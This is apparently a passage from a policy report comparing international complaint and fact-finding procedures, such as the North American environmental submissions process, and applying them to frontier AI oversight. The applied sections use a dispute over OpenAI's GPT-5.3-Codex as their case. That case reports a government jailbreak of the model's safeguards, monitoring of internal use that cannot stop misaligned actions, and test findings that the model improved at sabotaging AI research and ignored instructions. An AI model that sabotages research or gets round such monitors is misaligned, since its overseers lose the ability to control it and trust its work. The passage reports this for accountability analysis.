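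In 1996, worker delegates to the International Labour Organization (ILO) complained about forced labour in Myanmar. The government refused to admit the ILO's commission of inquiry, so its members took testimony from people who had fled to neighbouring countries. They concluded in 1998 that forced labour was widespread and systematic, and in 2000 the ILO asked its members, for the first time, to review their relations with a member state. Investigators who are denied access to an AI laboratory could similarly interview former employees, although many of them will have signed confidentiality agreements.

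### Complaints against companies under the OECD guidelines

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes guidelines on responsible conduct for multinational companies. They aren't binding on companies, but each of the roughly 50 governments that support them must run a national contact point to hear complaints. A 2023 update added expectations about how companies develop, sell and use technology, so the guidelines now clearly cover AI developers.

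Unions, campaign groups and others with a legitimate interest can file complaints. The contact point makes an initial assessment and offers mediation if the complaint merits further examination. Companies may decline to take part. The contact point publishes a statement at the end of the process. Some contact points, including the British one, say whether the company followed the guidelines. The American one does not, which is a disadvantage for complainants because many frontier developers are American.

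In February 2013, Privacy International and four other groups complained to the UK contact point about Gamma International, a British company linked to the FinFisher spyware, alleging that Bahrain had used the spyware against activists. Gamma would not name its customers, and mediation produced no agreement. In February 2015, the contact point published its finding that Gamma had no proper human rights policy and had not adequately checked the risks of its business. But it could not verify that Gamma had supplied Bahrain, so it did not hold the company responsible for the alleged use of the spyware there. The contact point recommended changes but had no power to impose them.

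The groups' complaint succeeded over documents that Gamma should have had, but failed over the event they cared about most. The Italian data protection authority had a similar experience with OpenAI, but it could threaten a fine when it asked questions.

### How the procedures compare

The table includes the procedure run by Canada, Mexico and the United States, in which outsiders allege that one of the three is failing to enforce its environmental law.

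| Procedure | Who files | Against whom | Who decides to proceed | Does it decide the law? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU infringement complaint | Anyone | An EU member state | The Commission | Only if the case reaches the Court of Justice | Negotiation, a court ruling, possibly fines |
| European Ombudsman | EU citizens, residents and organisations | An EU institution | The Ombudsman | It can find maladministration, without binding force | A proposed solution, recommendation or criticism |
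| Aarhus committee | Any member of the public | A party to the convention | The committee | Yes, though it is not a court | Recommendations, and measures if the parties agree |
| ILO representation | Unions and employers' associations | A state that has ratified the labour convention | The Governing Body | Yes, in a committee's conclusions | A report and follow-up by ILO experts |
| ILO complaint | Another ratifying state or a conference delegate | A state that has ratified the labour convention | The Governing Body | Yes, subject to the International Court of Justice | Recommendations, and in rare cases pressure from other members |
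| OECD contact point | Anyone with a legitimate interest | A multinational company | The national contact point | No, though some judge whether the company followed the guidelines | Mediation and a public statement |
| North American environmental procedure | A person or organisation from the three countries | Canada, Mexico or the United States | A secretariat, then a vote of the three governments | No | A published factual record |

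### Complaints in a future AI agreement

Plans for an international AI agreement tend to focus on inspection. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify countries whose regulation of civilian AI met international standards. Countries could then refuse imports whose supply chains relied on AI from uncertified countries. The model comes partly from aviation, where an international body audits national regulators. An outsider's complaint would fit well into such a scheme, for example by triggering an early audit of a regulator that had ignored a developer's broken promises.

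If outsiders had no role, states would have to accuse each other, which they are reluctant to do. Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of another party, but none seems to have done so since the treaty took effect in 1997. A government that suspects an ally of neglecting its AI rules will also weigh the risk to trade and to its own access to that ally's models.

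Governments object to complaints by outsiders on grounds of sovereignty. With limited staff, a government must choose which cases to pursue, and it answers to its own voters for those choices. A foreign campaign group isn't accountable to anyone in that country. Frontier AI makes the objection more serious. Most leading developers are in the United States and China, so most complaints would concern those two countries. A rival government could quietly help a group to file, and an inquiry might reveal details of models that the accused state considers a matter of national security.

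The standard reply is that a state exercises its sovereignty when it agrees to a procedure. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, made this point about treaties in 1923. This is a good answer to a government that joined and then resents the findings, but it does nothing to persuade one that is still deciding whether to join. An AI agreement would be worth much less without the United States or China.

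Such a government would need a narrower procedure than the Aarhus one. The agreement could hold each state only to its own published law, exclude military systems, and let investigators read secret documents without publishing them. It could also limit investigators to establishing facts, since the EU's refusal in 2017 suggests that even governments that support a procedure dislike being told they have broken the law. States should make fewer concessions over who can open an inquiry. If opening one requires a vote of governments, the United States and China could each trade favours to avoid being investigated, so the complaints most worth investigating would be the most likely to fail.

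## The North American factual record procedure and its results

Canada, Mexico and the United States have had a vote of that kind since 1994 in their procedure for complaints about environmental enforcement. A secretariat can investigate a complaint and publish a factual record only if two of the three governments tell it to, and the accused government has one of the three votes.

The secretariat belongs to the Commission for Environmental Cooperation (CEC) in Montreal, which the three countries set up alongside NAFTA, their 1994 trade agreement. A Council of their most senior environment officials governs the CEC. When the USMCA replaced NAFTA in July 2020, the complaint procedure moved into Articles 24.27 and 24.28 of the new agreement. The CEC's *The SEM Process in North America and Relevant Agreements* (2023) reproduces both articles. Complaints under the procedure are called "submissions".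 The fullest assessment of the procedure is the Environmental Law Institute's review in the CEC's *Submissions on Enforcement Matters* (2023), which covers the years to 2021.

### From complaint to factual record

Any citizen, permanent resident or organisation of the three countries can complain about any of the three governments. Complainants must give their name, identify the law concerned, provide enough evidence for a review, and say whether they have already written to the authorities. The Commission's guidelines limit complaints to fifteen pages.

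A complaint must also appear to be aimed at "promoting enforcement rather than at harassing industry". No company is formally accused in this procedure, but a complaint that a government has ignored pollution from a particular factory can still badly harm the factory's owner. Under the guidelines, reviewers therefore consider whether the complaint is really about the government's conduct and whether it comes from a competitor who might profit from it.

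The secretariat has 30 days to check these conditions and decide whether to ask the government for a response. It considers whether the complainant alleges harm, whether anyone has pursued domestic legal remedies, whether further study would serve the agreement's environmental goals, and whether the complaint relies only on press reports. The secretariat has read these criteria generously, according to the Environmental Law Institute. For example, complainants don't have to exhaust every remedy, and it is enough if somebody else has pursued one. If a filing doesn't meet the requirements, the complainant has 60 days to revise it.

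The government then has 60 days to respond. If it reports that the matter is already before a court or an administrative authority, the secretariat "shall proceed no further". Otherwise the secretariat has another 60 days to decide whether the response leaves central questions of fact open. If so, it recommends a factual record and gives its reasons to the Council. If not, the complaint ends.

The agreement sets no deadline for the Council's vote, although the guidelines aim for 60 working days. If two Council members vote for a record, the secretariat has 120 days to draft it. It must consider whatever the governments send, and may use public documents, material from interested people and work by independent experts. The governments then have 30 days to comment on the draft's accuracy. The secretariat publishes the final version, normally within another 30 days, unless two Council members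 object. A committee of trade and environment officials then considers whether the subject calls for joint projects, and the governments report on developments "as appropriate".

The complainant has no formal role after filing. She can't answer the government's response, even if it contains a mistake she could easily correct, and she doesn't see the draft.

According to the Commission for Environmental Cooperation, readers of a factual record draw their own conclusions about enforcement. Under the agreement, a government has not failed to enforce its law if its inaction reflects a reasonable use of discretion or a good-faith decision to spend its resources elsewhere. The record contains no assessment of whether either excuse applies.

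### What changed in 2020

| | 1994 agreement | USMCA |
|---|---|---|
| Laws covered | Environmental statutes and regulations, sometimes including provincial and municipal ones | Only national laws that the central government can enforce |
| Who may complain | Any person or non-governmental organisation living or based in the three countries | Citizens, permanent residents and organisations formed under the law of one of the three |
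| Deadline for a draft record | None at first; 180 working days from 2012 | 120 calendar days |
| Publication | If two-thirds of the Council voted for it | Automatic unless two Council members object |
| Follow-up | None in the agreement; private updates between governments from 2014 | Review by a committee, and government updates "as appropriate" |

The new publication rule has made little difference so far, because the Council had voted to publish every finished record under the old rule. The restriction to national law probably matters more, since states and provinces do much of the environmental enforcement in North America.

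The shorter drafting time could make the records worse. In about four months, the secretariat has to hire experts, obtain documents from a government, analyse them and translate the result into three languages. After the 180-day target took effect in 2012, the secretariat met it for only four of the next seven drafts. The Environmental Law Institute recommends some flexibility in the drafting time, which seems right because drafting is the only stage at which anyone independent looks for new facts.

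The move into the USMCA also ties the procedure to the future of a trade agreement. The three countries were due to review the agreement jointly in 2026, and the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* calls the potential outcomes unclear.

### Twenty-seven years of complaints

The Environmental Law Institute, a non-profit in Washington, wrote its review for the Commission, so it was assessing its own client, but the review was quite critical. The institute examined the documents on all 102 complaints filed by the end of 2021 and interviewed 16 people, including officials, former Commission staff, complainants and academics. It also surveyed past complainants. Only 13 responded, but together they had filed 24 of the complaints.

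Fifty-three complaints concerned Mexico, 33 Canada and 14 the United States, and two concerned both Canada and the United States. Most of the complaints about Mexico came from Mexicans, although some of the procedure's designers had expected them to come from American and Canadian competitors. Professional campaign groups were involved in nearly two-thirds of all complaints. Companies filed six complaints, none of which led to a factual record.

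By the end of 2021 the Commission had published 24 factual records, which dealt with 26 of the 102 complaints. The Institute reported a steep fall in the success rate, from 39 percent of complaints filed between 1995 and 2000 to 14 percent of those filed between 2013 and 2018. But six complaints were still open when it finished counting, and the Commission for Environmental Cooperation's list of publications shows that all six have since produced records. These concern a property development in León, a bus line in Mexico City, hydraulic fracturing in Nuevo León, loggerhead turtles, the vaquita porpoise and the North Atlantic right whale. That makes 30 records in all and changes the trend considerably:

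| Complaints filed | Number | Led to a record by end of 2021 | Led to a record by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 28 | 11 (39%) | 11 (39%) |
| 2001–2006 | 30 | 11 (37%) | 11 (37%) |
| 2007–2012 | 22 | 2 (9%) | 2 (9%) |
| 2013–2018 | 14 | 2 (14%) | 4 (29%) |
| 2019–2021 | 8 | 0 | 4 (50%) |

The procedure worked very badly for complaints filed between 2007 and 2012. It has partly recovered since, but the recovery involves few cases, and people use the procedure less than they used to. An undated count in *Submissions on Enforcement Matters*, a set of slides from the Commission for Environmental Cooperation, gives a total of 116 complaints. Of the 14 added since 2021, 13 concern Mexico and one concerns Canada.

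Records also take years. For complaints filed between 2001 and 2006, the average time from filing to publication was 80 months. The slowest, about coal-fired power plants in the United States, took from 2004 to 2014. The first two records on complaints from 2013 to 2018 averaged 35 months, but the later two took longer. At the end of 2021, 38 months after it was filed, the complaint about fracturing was still awaiting a Council vote. The right whale complaint was filed in October 2021, and the Council didn't authorise a record until 2025.

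The Environmental Law Institute concluded that the procedure produces useful information, but it did not find enough evidence that the procedure consistently improves enforcement. Survey respondents likewise agreed more that the procedure generated useful information (an average of 3.54 on a scale from 1, strong disagreement, to 5) than that it promoted enforcement (2.69). More than half of the complaints they had filed led to a record, twice the usual share, so complainants as a whole would probably have given lower scores.

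Some of the information comes from the governments' responses, which may explain a decision that officials had never explained. But respondents were evenly divided on whether the response they got was helpful, and many responses read like legal defences. Governments have also been slow to send documents for records that the Council has approved, so the secretariat has had to rely on contractors who file requests under each country's freedom of information law. Because the new deadlines leave no time to do this after the Council votes, the contractors sometimes file the requests beforehand.

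### Alberta's tailings ponds

The facts in the record on Alberta's oil sands were probably the hardest to establish, because any leaks from the mines' waste ponds would be underground, where nobody can see them. The ponds hold more than a trillion litres of toxic waste near the Athabasca River, according to a press report summarised in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *It's Official*. Canada's Fisheries Act forbids putting harmful substances into water where fish live.

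An earlier complaint about the ponds, from 2010, did not lead to a factual record. The secretariat recommended one, but Canada said the matter was already before a court, and in January 2015 the Council voted unanimously against preparing it. The United States joined that vote, although it said it was "not satisfied" that the case Canada cited counted as a pending proceeding.

The Commission for Environmental Cooperation's *Alberta Tailings Ponds II* (2020) reports that two campaign groups, Environmental Defence Canada and the American Natural Resources Defense Council, complained again on 26 June 2017, together with a Canadian resident, Daniel T'seleie. They asserted that Canada was failing to enforce the Fisheries Act against the leaks. This time the Council agreed to a record, in August 2018, but limited what the secretariat could examine to the published scientific literature, the relationship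 between Alberta and the federal government at the sites named in the complaint, and how a monitoring programme worked. The Council excluded enforcement, the subject of the complaint, on the ground that Canada had already shown a reasonable exercise of discretion.

Natural bitumen in the oil sands region puts chemicals into the groundwater similar to those in the mines' waste ponds, so finding them in a well doesn't prove that a pond leaks. The Canadian Environmental Law Association's *Weight of Evidence Approach to Tailing Pond Releases to Groundwater* (2026) quotes a 2014 study by Frank and colleagues that tried to tell the two sources apart by comparing the chemical profile of the mines' waste water with that of groundwater near two ponds. In six samples the profiles were similar enough to imply "a common source". Two of the six came from groundwater rising less than a metre below the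 bed of the Athabasca, which suggested that the waste water was reaching the river.

The secretariat published its record in September 2020, after a little over three years, and relied partly on the industry's own data. The Association quotes the record's conclusion that a monitoring report from Syncrude, one of the mining companies, showed "consistent evidence of seepage" from tailings ponds into groundwater. Evidence from a company's own monitoring is hard for the company to dismiss. It is also awkward for the government, which could have read the same report.

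The record did not settle how much the ponds leak or whether Canada should have prosecuted anyone. According to the Canadian Environmental Law Association, Canada's environment ministry had not worked out the amount of leakage. The complainants nevertheless treated the record as close to a verdict. Environmental Defence's *Tailings ponds facts* (2023) says the Commission found the ponds to be apparently in breach of the Fisheries Act. The facts may well support that legal conclusion, but a campaign group that attributes its own reading to the investigators gives the government an easy reason to dismiss both the reading and the record.

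*Government action holding oilsands operators to account on tailings management long overdue* (2020), from the Pembina Institute, a Canadian energy think tank, was more careful. It called the finding independent validation of damage that experts already understood well, and complained that governments had not acted. Governments were slow to act afterwards too. At a parliamentary hearing in 2023, held after leaks at another mine, Kearl, had become public, a member asked the head of Alberta's energy regulator whether all the ponds were leaking. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he answered that all of them had extensive monitoring programmes. When she asked again, he said that the regulator had asked every mine for an assessment and that experts were evaluating the results. The factual record doesn't seem to have led to any prosecution. Its main use has been in advocacy, where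 the complainants can now cite an international body instead of themselves.

### The lead smelter in Tijuana

The pollution in the Metales y Derivados case was easy to find. An American-owned company had recycled lead in Tijuana until Mexico's environmental authority closed the plant in 1994. The owner returned to California, where Mexico could not easily enforce an arrest warrant, and left thousands of tonnes of contaminated waste in the open above a residential neighbourhood. On 23 October 1998, a San Diego group and local residents complained that Mexico was failing to enforce its hazardous waste law.

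The secretariat published its record in February 2002. It described the contamination and its dangers to health, and stated that the measures taken so far had neither stopped the pollution from spreading nor kept people off the site. This is about as close as a factual record can come to criticizing a government, but it did not determine whether Mexico had broken its obligations or had simply lacked the money to clean up after an owner who had fled.

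In 2004 the Mexican authorities agreed on a clean-up plan with the residents. Mexico and the United States then worked on the site together and finished in 2008, ten years after the complaint and fourteen after the plant closed. This is one of the best results in the procedure's history, but it is hard to say how much of it the record caused, because the residents had campaigned throughout and the press had taken an interest. The Environmental Law Institute lists several other improvements that followed a record, including better procedures in Canadian fisheries and voluntary changes at a Mexican shrimp farm, but warns that nobody has confirmed the link. Since 2014, governments have used closed meetings to discuss what they did after each record, so outsiders can't check.

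Most people who lived near the Tijuana smelter knew about the waste before the investigation, so the record was valuable there because an official body confirmed it. In Alberta, the leak itself was in dispute, and the record narrowed the disagreement. Yet the clean-up followed in Tijuana, where the facts were obvious, the site was small and both governments could agree on what to do. Closing the leaks in Alberta would cost some of Canada's largest companies a great deal of money.

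### Governments that vote on their own cases

The accused government also, by custom, drafts the resolution that sets the scope of the investigation into its own conduct. It then agrees the wording in private with the other two governments, without the complainant or the secretariat. Several people told the Environmental Law Institute that they suspected the governments of trading favours.

In 2001 the Council narrowed four of the five investigations then before it. One complaint alleged that the United States systematically failed to protect migratory birds from logging, but the Council limited the inquiry to two incidents that the complainants had mentioned as examples in a single paragraph. It limited a complaint about logging in British Columbia to one road, and a complaint about mining there to two mines. The Commission's own public advisory committee objected before the vote and again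 after the records came out. In 2010 the Council cut an inquiry into Canada's protection of endangered species to six species out of scores. The lawyers at Ecojustice, a Canadian group, withdrew the complaint and said they saw no further use for the procedure.

Outright refusals also became common. By the end of 2021, the Council had rejected five of the ten recommendations it had voted on for complaints filed between 2007 and 2018. Governments also argued that a pending court case or administrative proceeding should end the matter. The secretariat examines such claims, and it has accepted only four among the 75 complaints that reached this stage. But the Council can still refuse the record on the same ground, as it did with Alberta's ponds in 2015. A few weeks earlier, Canada and Mexico had voted against a record on salmon farms, while the United States voted for it because it thought the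 proceedings concerned something else.

The governments give several reasons for keeping control. Officials told the Institute that the Commission is an intergovernmental body, not a court, so its results ought to reflect its members' views. They regard limits on scope as a check on a secretariat that might exceed its authority. One said the procedure was always meant for specific lapses, not broad areas of policy. In 2014 the Council refused to allow a factual record on polar bears because it thought the government's response had already supplied more than enough information and further inquiry would waste public money.

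The argument for limiting investigations to specific lapses has some force. Investigators can find out what happened on one logging road, whereas finding that a government fails "systematically" comes close to judging how it sets priorities. But a government accused of neglect shouldn't choose which incidents are investigated. It can easily explain two bad incidents as a sensible use of limited staff, but two hundred would be much harder to explain, and the limits on scope prevent anyone from counting them.

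The Environmental Law Institute's proposals are modest. Complainants could send a short reply to the government's response and, if both sides agreed, meet the government for mediation while the Council was considering its vote. Records could contain limited recommendations, and governments could publish their updates. Some of the institute's interviewees wanted Council members to announce their intended votes in advance or debate them in public. Academic critics would go further and have the Council normally accept the secretariat's recommendation. A 1994 presidential order already directs the United States to do this "to the greatest extent practicable", though that commitment is less of a burden for a country that has been the subject of only 16 of 102 complaints.

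Another solution is to extend a change that the USMCA made to the publication rule, under which a record is published unless two governments object. The three countries could apply the same rule to the decision to investigate, so that an investigation goes ahead unless two governments object. The secretariat would write the terms, and the Council could cut them only by a public vote with reasons. Two governments could still block a case, but delay would no longer help the accused government. In one period, the Council took more than two years on average to vote. The governments might respond by cutting the Commission's budget, which they fund in equal shares, so the reform depends on their tolerating some embarrassment.

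### Copying the procedure for AI

The duty to respond is the most useful feature to copy. A complaint that passes a fairly low threshold obliges a national government to explain itself in writing within 60 days, and the Commission puts the response on a public register, except for confidential material. Neither the AI Office nor California's attorney general owes an ordinary complainant a comparable response. The Commission also keeps an online table of its deadlines and marks the missed ones in red, which costs almost nothing. The test of whether a complaint is aimed at harassing industry would also suit AI, because a few rich developers have a strong incentive to sponsor complaints about how governments treat their rivals.

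An AI agreement would also need a broader scope than the USMCA, which covers only laws that the central government can enforce. That limit would exclude California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the main American rules on frontier models. The rule on pending proceedings could also do more harm in an AI agreement, because a government could block complaints about its own inaction by opening a slow investigation into a developer. The agreement should let a complaint continue unless the proceeding is likely to resolve the same question within a fixed time.

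Fact-finding is the part of the procedure that depends most on the field. A second laboratory can retest groundwater, and the waste in Tijuana lay in the open for more than a decade. But a developer can replace an AI model within months, so the version in the complaint may no longer be running anywhere by the time a council has voted. An agreement would have to require developers to preserve the model and its test records from the day a complaint arrives.

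Environmental investigators can also draw on permits, impact assessments and inspection reports, most of which are in government files and available under freedom of information laws. AI companies hold much of the equivalent material on frontier models, and those laws don't normally cover it. The Alberta factual record could cite Syncrude's monitoring because the company had to monitor its ponds and report the results. Legislators would first have to require similar reports from AI companies.

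Investigators of AI complaints would also need legal protection. The 1994 agreement gave the Commission's staff immunity for their work, but the agreements that replaced it dropped the clause. When the Environmental Law Institute wrote its review, Mexico had not confirmed the Commission's status. By then, a private party had already drawn the Commission into a Mexican lawsuit connected with an open complaint. A secretariat that asked questions about a frontier AI developer could expect to be drawn into lawsuits too, against much better-funded lawyers.

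## What findings of fact can settle without deciding the law

The secretariat that investigated Alberta's tailings ponds could report that they were leaking, but not that Canada had broken the law by failing to stop the leaks. An investigator of AI complaints under the same restriction could still settle many questions, because people who argue about an AI rule usually also disagree about what happened. How much is left for a court to decide depends on the rule's wording and on how carefully the investigator writes up the findings.

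### What a fact-finder can state

The easiest findings to make are about what a document said and when. A company can quickly replace the safety framework on its website, so an investigator first needs the version in force on the date of the alleged breach, either from the company's files or from an archived copy.

Investigators can often establish the order of events without exact times. If employees across a company were already using a model when the safety team finished rating it, then use began before the rating was complete, whatever the framework required.

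Investigators can also find out what people knew and when. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous. An investigator could ask who realised this, when, and what prompted it. The answer may well be in the company's records, because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits it to documenting the reports that go to its Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that recommends safeguards, along with the group's decisions and reasons.

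It is harder to show that somebody did not do something than that they did. If a company's test log has no entry for a promised test, the investigator can safely say so. To say that nobody ran the test, she needs some reason to think the log is complete, such as entries for every comparable test.

Findings about a model's behaviour are reliable only if the investigator describes the conditions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, spent about ten hours looking for a jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex before its release. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that defeats a model's safeguards. According to OpenAI, the Institute found one that worked on 77.8 percent of the prohibited cyber requests in a test set, with up to 200 attempts at each request. Another laboratory with the same model, safeguards and test set should get a similar figure.

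Findings about causes are the most ambitious kind. To conclude that a missing monitor caused an intrusion, an investigator must show that the intrusion probably would not have happened with the monitor switched on. With software, she can sometimes test this by running the same model on the same task many times, with and without the monitor. Showing this would establish a cause in the ordinary sense, but before holding anyone responsible, a court may also require proof of, for instance, whether the company could have foreseen the harm.

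### Where the facts run out

The jailbreak figure does not settle whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's framework requires "robust and effective" safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A critic could argue that a safeguard experts defeated in about ten hours is not robust. OpenAI knew about that jailbreak and about six more from its own testing campaign, and released the model anyway. It reasoned that further jailbreaks would be hard to find, and that anyone who used one would still face monitoring and the loss of their account.

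Judging whether a company acted reasonably raises the same difficulty, because it means comparing what the company did with what a careful company would have done. An investigator can establish what other developers did at the time, what an extra test would have cost and how long it would have delayed the release, but someone else has to decide how much care the law requires.

Laws define intent differently. One law may apply only if a company meant to mislead people, another if it knew its statement was false or didn't care whether it was. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the legislature amended SB 53 to exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. An investigator might find that the person who wrote a misleading sentence had received contrary test results two days earlier. That would be strong evidence of bad faith, but a court would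 have to decide whether it was enough.

### One accusation in five questions

The Midas Project's accusation that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without promised safeguards sounds like a single claim. It contains at least five questions.

| Question | Kind | Where the answer would come from |
|---|---|---|
| What was the wording of the framework on the release date? | Fact | The published version |
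| How had OpenAI rated the model? | Fact | The system card and internal records |
| Which safeguards were running? | Fact | Logs, internal reports and interviews |
| What did that wording require? | Law | A court |
| Did any departure break SB 53? | Mixed | A court, using the facts above |

The framework's wording is easy to check. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, has a table with one column for risks and another for safeguards. For models with High cyber capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment (roughly, harmful behaviour by the model itself) "for large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI relies on a phrase about long-range autonomy, which is in the risks column.

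The requirement concerns wide use of the model inside OpenAI, not its release to customers, which changes the accusation. An investigator would therefore need to know when such use began and how many employees were involved. OpenAI gave neither the date nor the number in the system card. If wide use began before SB 53 took effect, the investigator would also need to know whether it continued afterwards.

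Nobody disputes the rating. OpenAI treated the model as High because it had passed the thresholds in all three of the company's cyber evaluations. In one of them, a set of attacks on simulated networks, it completed 80 percent of the scenarios, compared with about 53 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex. But it solved none of the challenges in a benchmark that Irregular, an outside security lab, ran. An investigator can report all of this without deciding whether the model deserved the rating.

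OpenAI said that, to prevent misuse, it had trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations and set up a system for restricting risky accounts. It also said it monitored its own employees' use of Codex to detect misalignment, but asynchronously, so the monitoring could not stop the model before it acted. In a concession as useful as any an investigator could expect from an interview, OpenAI said this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, the document in which it explains why its safeguards are sufficient.

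The admission still doesn't prove that OpenAI departed from the framework, because the framework accepts grounds other than monitoring, including that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. The two sides are therefore closer than their public argument suggested. On OpenAI's reading, a model without long-range autonomy needs no misalignment safeguards. The stricter reading requires them, but OpenAI can meet that requirement by showing that the model lacks autonomy. The readings differ mainly over what OpenAI has to show, which matters because it had only proxy tests for autonomy.

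The system card's evidence on autonomy is mixed. US government testers found that the model was still making progress after tens of hours of work. Irregular found that it often gave up or asked for hints, contrary to instructions. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, noted that the model had become better at sabotaging AI research in its tests, and that this might reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely mainly on what a model can't do.

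What the wording required is a question of interpretation. OpenAI can point out that the framework calls its safeguards "risk-specific", and argue that a safeguard against a danger that depends on autonomy has no purpose without autonomy. But the safeguards column lists its own conditions, such as "for external deployment", and autonomy is not among them. Before the dispute began, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* took the stricter reading, that the safeguards are required even without autonomy, though it qualified this with "probably". The stricter reading seems more natural, but not so clearly that an investigator could report it as fact. She could report how OpenAI's staff understood the passage in 2025. A court might find that helpful, or it might hold that a published promise means what the public would take it to mean.

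Even a clear departure might not settle the case under SB 53. The text on Public.Law does not address trivial departures from a framework. It is also uncertain which document was the framework. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it calls its framework under the California law (OpenAI 2026). OpenAI explains there that the Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach and sometimes goes beyond legal requirements. An investigator could find out what OpenAI had designated as its framework in February. The company didn't publicly argue at the time that the Preparedness Framework wasn't binding. A spokesperson told Nolan only that the company was "confident" it had complied with SB 53.

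Another legal question is whether the explanatory note in the system card materially changed the framework or only explained what the text had always meant. Only a material change would trigger the 30-day deadline, which gave OpenAI until 7 March to publish the modified text with a justification. An investigator could check what OpenAI had published by that date, but she couldn't decide whether the note was a material change.

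She would have less to check under the newer framework. OpenAI commits in it to applying "appropriate" mitigations, and the framework has no equivalent of the line on misalignment safeguards for models with a High cyber rating.

### Conditional findings

An investigator who can't choose between two readings can state what follows from each. Suppose she had confirmed that OpenAI's employees used GPT-5.3-Codex widely, and had found no internal report on misalignment beyond what the system card describes. She might then write:

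- If the framework required misalignment safeguards for every model with a High cyber rating in wide internal use, OpenAI departed from it, unless it had adequately shown that the model lacked autonomy or met another accepted ground.
- If the framework required them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the evidence does not establish a departure, although OpenAI had no robust test for such autonomy.

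The Midas Project would know from these findings that it could stop arguing about the monitoring and concentrate on the wording and the autonomy tests. OpenAI would know how much depended on a sentence it could easily rewrite. The Attorney General could judge the strength of a lawsuit before starting one. None of them would have to accept the investigator's opinion on the law, because she would have reported only facts.

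Conditional findings quickly become unwieldy. Three ambiguous terms with two readings each produce eight combinations, so an investigator should cover only the readings that somebody has seriously put forward. The July 2026 accusation that OpenAI's experimental models had reached the "Critical" level would need several conditional findings. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), the founder of the Midas Project relied on a "plain reading" of the framework. One way for a model to reach "Critical" is to execute "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a high-level goal. Investigators can establish what instructions the models had and how the target was defended. But the framework doesn't define "hardened" and gives only examples of what counts as novel.

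Journalists may also quote the conclusion without the condition attached to it. An investigator can make this harder by putting both readings in the same sentence and by not summarising the result as a win for either side.

### Standards of proof

A finding also depends on how sure the investigator has to be. International inquiries often use "reasonable grounds to believe", which means that reliable evidence would lead a sensible person to think something happened, even if another explanation remains possible. Civil courts in Britain and the United States normally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, which is called the balance of probabilities in Britain and the preponderance of the evidence in the United States. A California court would normally apply that standard to a claim for civil penalties. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

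Suppose a developer promised to test a model before release, and the only test report is dated three days after release. A former employee says the team ran the test late. The developer replies that it ran the test on time but was slow to write it up. This evidence probably gives reasonable grounds to believe the test was late. It may not show that the test was more likely than not late, especially if the employee left after a quarrel and the developer often writes its reports late.

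Suppose the developer's server logs show no sign of the test in the week before release. A late test is then the more likely explanation, so the claim is proved on the balance of probabilities. It would still not be proved beyond reasonable doubt if the developer sometimes ran tests on a supplier's computers and nobody had kept those logs. If the investigator wrote only that the test "was late", readers wouldn't know which standard of proof the finding met or that relevant logs might be missing.

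If the evidence doesn't meet the standard of proof, the investigator has found only that the allegation is unproven. Not showing that the test was late, for example, doesn't establish that it was on time.

Splitting an accusation into parts can also mislead readers. Suppose an investigator considers each of three claims 70 percent likely: that employees used a model widely, that the safeguards were missing, and that nobody had shown a lack of autonomy. Each claim meets the balance-of-probabilities standard, but if the three are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about 34 percent. A reader who sees three separate findings will probably conclude that the whole accusation is more likely true than not, so the investigator should also state how confident she is that all three claims are true.

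### Fact-finders with limited mandates

For more than a century, governments have used investigators who can't rule on the law. The Hague Convention of 1899 introduced international commissions of inquiry for factual disputes that involved neither the honour nor the vital interests of the states concerned. A commission could report only the facts, and the governments remained free to decide what to do about them.

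The best-known case is also one of the least purely factual. In October 1904, Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British trawlers at the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, apparently mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. The attack killed two fishermen and led to talk of war in Britain. A commission of five admirals, from Britain, Russia, France, the United States and Austria-Hungary, reported in February 1905. They found that there were no torpedo boats in the area, and most of them concluded that opening fire was not justifiable. Russia paid about £65,000 in compensation.

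The commission went beyond what the Convention envisaged because Britain and Russia had expressly asked the admirals to consider responsibility and blame. "Justifiable" is a judgement, and without it Russia could more easily have argued that its officers had made a reasonable mistake. The admirals softened this judgement by adding that their findings did not discredit the Russian commander's military ability or humanity.

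An inquiry into the sinking of the *Tubantia*, a Dutch liner, kept more closely to questions of fact. The ship sank in March 1916, while the Netherlands was neutral. Germany admitted that the torpedo was its own but maintained that a submarine had fired it at a British warship ten days earlier and that the liner had run into it. In 1922 a commission found that a German submarine had torpedoed the *Tubantia*. It left open whether the commander had done so knowingly or by mistake, but Germany still paid compensation.

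In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents and determines their probable cause, but it doesn't assign legal blame. Congress has barred the use of the Board's reports in lawsuits for damages. The bar doesn't cover the separate factual reports by the Board's investigators. Investigators may testify about the facts they found but may not offer expert opinions. Airlines and manufacturers take part in investigations and supply engineers, but lawyers and insurers can't represent them there.

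This arrangement encourages companies to cooperate, since the Board's conclusions can't be used as evidence against them in a damages suit. It also lets a company that may be at fault help explain what went wrong. AI investigators would face a similar trade-off, because the people who understand a frontier model best usually work for its developer. If lawmakers gave AI companies similar protection, they should keep the American distinction between conclusions and underlying facts, and let victims use the facts in court.

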